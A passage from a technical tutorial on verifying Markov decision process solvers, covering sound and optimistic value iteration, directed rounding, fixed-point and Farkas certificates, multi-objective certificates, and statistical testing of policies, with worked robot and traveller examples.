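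Sound value iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen introduced in 2018, tracks unfinished runs. Let x(s) be the probability that a run from state s has crashed after some number of steps, and y(s) the probability that it is still undecided. If V is the highest true risk of any state, the risk from s is at most x(s) + y(s)V. For the state with the highest risk, this gives V ≤ x(s)/(1 − y(s)). The largest such ratio over all states is therefore an upper bound on V, and the smallest is a lower bound on every state's risk. The looping robot has only one undecided state, and after one update its ratio is 0.0001/0.0002, or exactly 0.5. When the agent has a choice of actions, the algorithm must also keep its bounds valid if the best action changes.

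Optimistic value iteration, published by Hartmanns and Kaminski in 2020, runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. If one more update doesn't raise the guess in any state, the guess is a valid upper bound. Otherwise the algorithm continues value iteration from below and guesses again later. Adding 0.01 to the early result of 0.0002 gives a guess of 0.0102. The next update raises it to about 0.0103, so the guess fails this check.

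| Method | Updates | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, tolerance 0.0001 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Interval iteration, gap 0.01 | 23,024 | 0.495 to 0.505 |
| Optimistic value iteration, gap 0.01 | about 19,560 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |

These methods have proofs, but their published pseudocode and implementations can still contain mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues found an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration, which affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. They also report that mcsta, an established program for analysing MDPs, implements interval iteration for expected rewards in a way that never finishes on some inputs.

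### Rounding in the right direction

Fast solvers use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. By default the processor rounds each result to the nearest floating-point number, so a computed lower bound can end up slightly above the true value, or an upper bound slightly below it.

Directed rounding prevents rounding errors from invalidating the bounds. Modern processors can round every result down while computing lower bounds and up while computing upper bounds. A transition probability such as 1/3 has no exact floating-point form, so the program stores one number just below it and another just above. All the numbers must also be non-negative, because otherwise the product of two lower bounds may not be a lower bound. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1.

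The bounds may now stop converging, because rounding can cancel the small improvement from each update. But they remain correct, and the gap between them includes all the rounding error.

Kohlen and colleagues proved such a program correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). Their proof extends from the definition of an MDP down to low-level code that a compiler can translate into machine code. It guarantees that the returned numbers are valid bounds after any number of updates, but not that the bounds converge.

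The program reached a gap of 0.000001 within ten minutes on all 49 benchmark instances, which had between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as two unverified versions. The code that reads the model and merges its end components is unverified, so an error there could still produce a wrong answer.

### Certificates

Proving a solver correct takes a lot of work, and changing the solver means revising the proof. Alternatively, an unverified solver can produce a certificate with its answer, so that only the program that checks certificates has to be verified. Kohlen and colleagues note that developers can then keep improving the solver freely. The disadvantage is that the checker has to read the entire model.

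For an upper bound on risk, the certificate is one number per state, and the test is the one from optimistic value iteration. The looping robot's certificate might be 0.51. One update gives

0.0001 + 0.9998 × 0.51 = 0.509998,

which is no higher than 0.51, so the bound is valid. A claimed upper bound of 0.49 fails, because the update raises it to 0.490002.

In this proof, B(x) is the result of applying one update to the values x. B preserves order: if one set of values is at least as high as another in every state, it still is after an update. Since 0 ≤ x, B(0) ≤ B(x), and the test has shown that B(x) ≤ x, so B(0) ≤ x. Repeating the argument shows that the values stay at or below x after any number of updates starting from 0. Those values are the probabilities of a crash within one step, two steps and so on, so the probability of ever crashing is also at most x.

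The update uses a policy's action probabilities to bound that policy's risk, or the worst action in each state to bound the risk of every policy.

Correct bounds can fail the test. Suppose state A always leads to state B, which crashes with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends safely. Upper bounds of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B are both correct, but an update raises A's bound to 0.6, so they fail the test. The solver then has to supply a different certificate, such as 0.6 for both.

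### Why lower bounds need evidence of progress

A claimed lower bound on the probability of a crash can be false even if one update doesn't lower it. The bound of 0.49 for the looping robot passes this test, but so does a bound of 1 for a state that always leads back to itself and never crashes, because that state's update is x = x.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, rule this out by adding a rank to each state. The rank is a whole number or infinity, and a crash has rank 0. For a lower bound on the risk of every policy, the certificate must satisfy three conditions:

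- an update doesn't lower the claimed risk in any state;
- in every other state, each action has at least one possible outcome whose rank is lower by at least 1;
- every state with a positive claimed risk has a finite rank.

The looping robot has rank 1 because a crash is always possible on the next step. A finite rank for the harmless state would have to be lower than itself, which is impossible, so its rank must be infinite and its claimed risk must be 0.

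These conditions are sufficient because the claimed risk can't fall on average from one step to the next. A run that keeps returning to states of finite rank almost surely crashes, and the claimed risk is zero in all other states. In the long run, therefore, only runs that crash contribute to the average claimed risk.

Checking a claim that *some* policy has at least a certain risk requires one more restriction. The robot can wait at its depot forever, and waiting preserves any claimed value, including a risk of 0.9. The rank therefore counts only actions that preserve the claimed value and may also lead closer to a crash. This excludes waiting, and the fast route supports a claimed risk of at most 0.2.

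For expected costs, Chatterjee and colleagues mainly treat a run that never reaches its goal as having infinite cost. Upper bounds then need the evidence of progress, because a zero-cost loop gives the equation x = x, which any finite value satisfies even though never leaving the loop has infinite cost. Lower bounds need extra evidence only where the claimed cost is infinite.

### How well checking works in practice

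Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, another established program for analysing MDPs, and used Isabelle/HOL to prove that the certificates are sound. They then used the proof to generate a checker that computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.

They tested the system on 366 instances from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set and 71 others, with a time limit of 15 minutes. Two methods for producing certificates worked best:

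- policy iteration in exact arithmetic, which never produced an invalid certificate;
- interval iteration with directed rounding and smoothing, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the old value and the updated one.

Between them, the two methods solved and certified 396 of 447 instances. The two groups of instances add up to 437, so one of the published counts must be wrong. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates.

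Producing certificates typically took up to twice as long as plain policy iteration and 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Also running the verified checker roughly doubled the time for policy iteration and caused some more instances to run out of time or memory. Models with up to 100,000 states usually received a certificate within a minute, and those with more than 10 million usually timed out. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states, and it spent much of that time reading the files.

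Chatterjee and colleagues describe this as the first formal certification of the benchmark set's reference results, and they report that none were wrong. Checking certificates also revealed bugs in their own additions to Storm during development. The programs that build the MDP from its description and convert it for the checker are not verified.

### Checking a policy for a CMDP

One certificate can show that a CMDP planner's policy meets the cost limits, and a separate one can show that no feasible policy earns a much higher return.

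An occupancy measure proves that the policy is feasible and earns its claimed return. Take the daily delivery robot that spends a day in the workshop after each crash, with γ = 0.9 and at most 1 discounted crash. The planner submits x(safe) = 4.1, x(fast) = 5 and x(repair) = 0.9. The checker confirms that no entry is negative and that both flow equations hold:

- depot: 4.1 + 5 = 1 + 0.9 × (4.1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.9);
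- workshop: 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.2 × 5.

The checker then calculates 0.2 × 5 = 1 discounted crash and a return of 4 × 4.1 + 10 × 5 = 66.4. Because these occupancies determine a policy with these totals, the checker doesn't have to simulate or solve anything. If the planner submitted only the policy, the checker would have to solve a system of linear equations to find the policy's cost.

Rounded occupancies rarely satisfy the flow equations exactly. A checker can instead accept upper bounds on the policy's expected cost from each state. If W(s) is the claimed bound, it has to satisfy

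W(s) ≥ expected cost now + γ × expected W of the next state,

and W at the start must be within the limit. A similar set of lower bounds proves the return. Both tests use inequalities, so rounding in the right direction keeps them valid.

Near-optimality takes a price λ per unit of cost and a value V(s) for each state. For every state and action, the checker tests whether

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′.

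If so, V at the start plus λ times the limit is a valid dual bound on the return of every feasible policy. For the robot, the planner can submit λ = 26.4, V(depot) = 40 and V(workshop) = 36:

| Action | Right side of the inequality | Value to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40 | 40 |
| Fast | 10 − 0.2 × 26.4 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 36) = 40 | 40 |
| Repair | 0 + 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 36 |

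The bound is 40 + 26.4 × 1 = 66.4, which equals the policy's return, so the policy is optimal. The robot that chooses fast and safe with equal probability earns 64.2, so by the same bound it is at most 2.2 below the optimal return.

Values from an approximate solver often violate the inequality slightly. Adding a constant k to every V(s) can fix this, because it raises the left side by k and the right side by only γk. If the largest violation is 0.01 and γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 to every value makes the certificate valid and raises the bound by only 0.1. The values can come from any solver, including a neural network, as long as the checker can test every state and action.

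### Proving that no policy meets the limits

A planner may mistakenly report that no feasible policy exists, for example if i-dual uses an estimate that overstates a secondary cost.

The traveller in the earlier example can go slowly (1 unit of fuel and 7 of time), at medium speed (5 and 4) or fast (9 and 2). Suppose the limits are now 3 units of fuel and 5 of time. If fuel has a weight of 3 and time a weight of 4, the weighted totals are 31 for slow, 31 for medium and 35 for fast, while the limits allow only 3 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 29. Any randomised choice has an average weighted total of at least 31, so it must break at least one limit.

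Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a proof always exists, because any system of linear inequalities either has a solution or has a weighted combination that is a contradiction, here "31 ≤ 29". For problems with several steps, the certificate also includes a lower bound on the remaining weighted cost from each state. A correct planner can therefore always submit either an occupancy measure that meets the limits or weights that prove there is none.

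This guarantee no longer holds if the policy must be deterministic. With limits of 5 and 5 and no medium option, the traveller has a feasible randomised policy but no feasible deterministic one, so no weights can prove that every deterministic policy is infeasible. Finding a feasible deterministic policy under several limits is NP-hard, so short proofs that none exists are unlikely in general.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) presents such certificates for questions like "can the agent reach its goal with probability at least 0.9 and meet an error with probability at most 0.2?" It also covers questions about long-run averages. If the answer is yes, the certificate consists of expected visit counts, from which the user can derive a policy. If the answer is no, it consists of weights and state values.

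The prototype computes certificates by linear programming. The table shows average times for some of the larger models in the experiments. "All" means proving that some policy meets all the requirements, and "at least one" means proving that every policy meets at least one of them.

| Model | States | Building the program | Solving, "all" | Solving, "at least one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireWire network protocol | 14,727 | 8–13 s | 0.08 s | 0.5 s |
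| Assigning network addresses | 12,881 | 72 s | not tested | 0.05 s |
| Client and server, long-run averages | 4,864 | 5–15 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Dining philosophers, long-run averages | 9,440 | 6–33 s | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |

Finding the certificate took less than two seconds on average for every model, but building the linear program took much longer. Storm answered most of the same questions in less than 0.1 seconds, without certificates. A program that always certifies its answer may have to solve two linear programs, because it isn't known in advance whether the answer is yes or no. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this earlier work has no formally verified checker.

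Baier and colleagues also use certificates to explain why a claim holds. They look for the smallest part of the model in which the claim is true, treating every transition out of that part as a failure. For the FireWire model, less than 1% of the states can be enough to show that a suitable policy exists. But finding the smallest part requires solving a mixed-integer program, and the solver often reached its five-minute limit. For claims about every policy, the smallest part was sometimes the whole model. The claim must also set a minimum, such as "avoid a crash with probability at least 0.9", because adding states can push a probability above a maximum.

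*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to requirements about what happens over an infinite run. Suppose one requirement is that a robot keeps returning to its charger, and another is that it eventually stays away for good. The robot can meet either requirement with certainty, but not both in the same run. If it chooses between them by tossing a fair coin at the start, it meets each with probability 0.5.

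A certificate for such a claim has to identify the groups of locations in which the robot can circulate forever. For each group, the solver picks one location and numbers the others by their distance to and from it. The checker uses these numbers to confirm that the robot can get from any location in the group to any other with no risk of leaving the group. Ranks like those of Chatterjee and colleagues then prove that no group could be larger. The rest of the certificate again consists of visit counts, or of weights and values.

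The size of these certificates grows linearly with the model but exponentially with the number of requirements. Some of this growth seems unavoidable, because Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether any group can satisfy all the requirements at once is NP-complete, so a short proof that no group can is unlikely to exist in general. They also show how to obtain the visit counts, weights and values from a faster method based on value iteration, which they implemented on top of Storm.

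### Testing a fixed policy by simulation

All these certificates require a pass through every state, which is impossible for the mazes with 10¹⁷ states on which Kurečka and colleagues tested Threshold UCT. Simulation still works at that size because the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states.

If a policy's risk is 0.001 or more, the chance of 3,000 independent runs without a violation is at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. About 3,000 clean runs therefore support a risk below 0.001 at 95% confidence. If there is one violation, the same conclusion takes about 4,700 runs. The tester has to choose the number of runs and the number of violations allowed before starting, because otherwise someone could keep adding runs until the result looked good.

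Testing more policies raises the chance that at least one passes wrongly. If ten policies each have a violation risk of 0.001 per run, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 3,000 runs without a violation. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5%, the tester can allow each policy only a 0.5% chance, which requires about 5,300 runs per policy without a violation.

Estimating an average takes more runs. If the return of a run always lies in a range of width 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives

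n = (10² / (2 × 0.1²)) × ln(2/0.05), or about 18,400 runs,

to be within 0.1 of the expected return with 95% confidence. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs.

A policy that uses its whole cost limit is unlikely to pass such a test, because its observed average is above the limit about half the time. Suppose the delivery robot's owner accepts a policy only if the observed average is at most 0.09 crashes, which is 0.01 below the limit to allow for sampling error. With about 15,000 runs, a policy above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. A robot that goes fast 40% of the time has 0.08 expected crashes and at least a 95% chance of passing, but its expected return is 6.4 instead of 7.

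The runs must also be complete. The looping robot takes 5,000 steps on average to crash or reach its goal. If the tester stops each run after 100 steps and counts unfinished runs as safe, only about 1% appear to crash, although the true risk is 50%. Counting unfinished runs as failures avoids this underestimate but can overestimate the risk.

If the owner of a mixture policy plans to draw one policy from it and use that policy for every run, the tester should test that policy, because drawing a new one for each run measures only the average over the mixture. Simulating a policy also doesn't show how much better another policy could be, so proving that it is near-optimal still requires a dual bound.

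### What each check takes on trust

| Check | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Interval iteration with directed rounding | Bounds on one probability or expected total | Correct model, correct merging of end components, correct solver |
| Fixed-point certificate | The same bounds | Correct model and checker |
| Occupancy measure | The policy's return and costs | Correct model and starting distribution; equations that hold exactly |
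| Price and state values | An upper bound on the return of every feasible policy | Correct model; a test of every state and action |
| Weights and state values | No policy meets all the limits | The same |
| Simulation | A bound on risk, cost or return, with some chance of error | Independent, complete runs under the same conditions as real use; a test fixed in advance |

The first five checks all use the same transition probabilities as the planner, so they can't detect an error in the model. Test runs in the real town could reveal one, but they would cause the damage the limit is meant to prevent. Even if the model is right, the cautious robot, with 0.08 expected crashes per run, would crash about 1,200 times in its 15,000 test runs.
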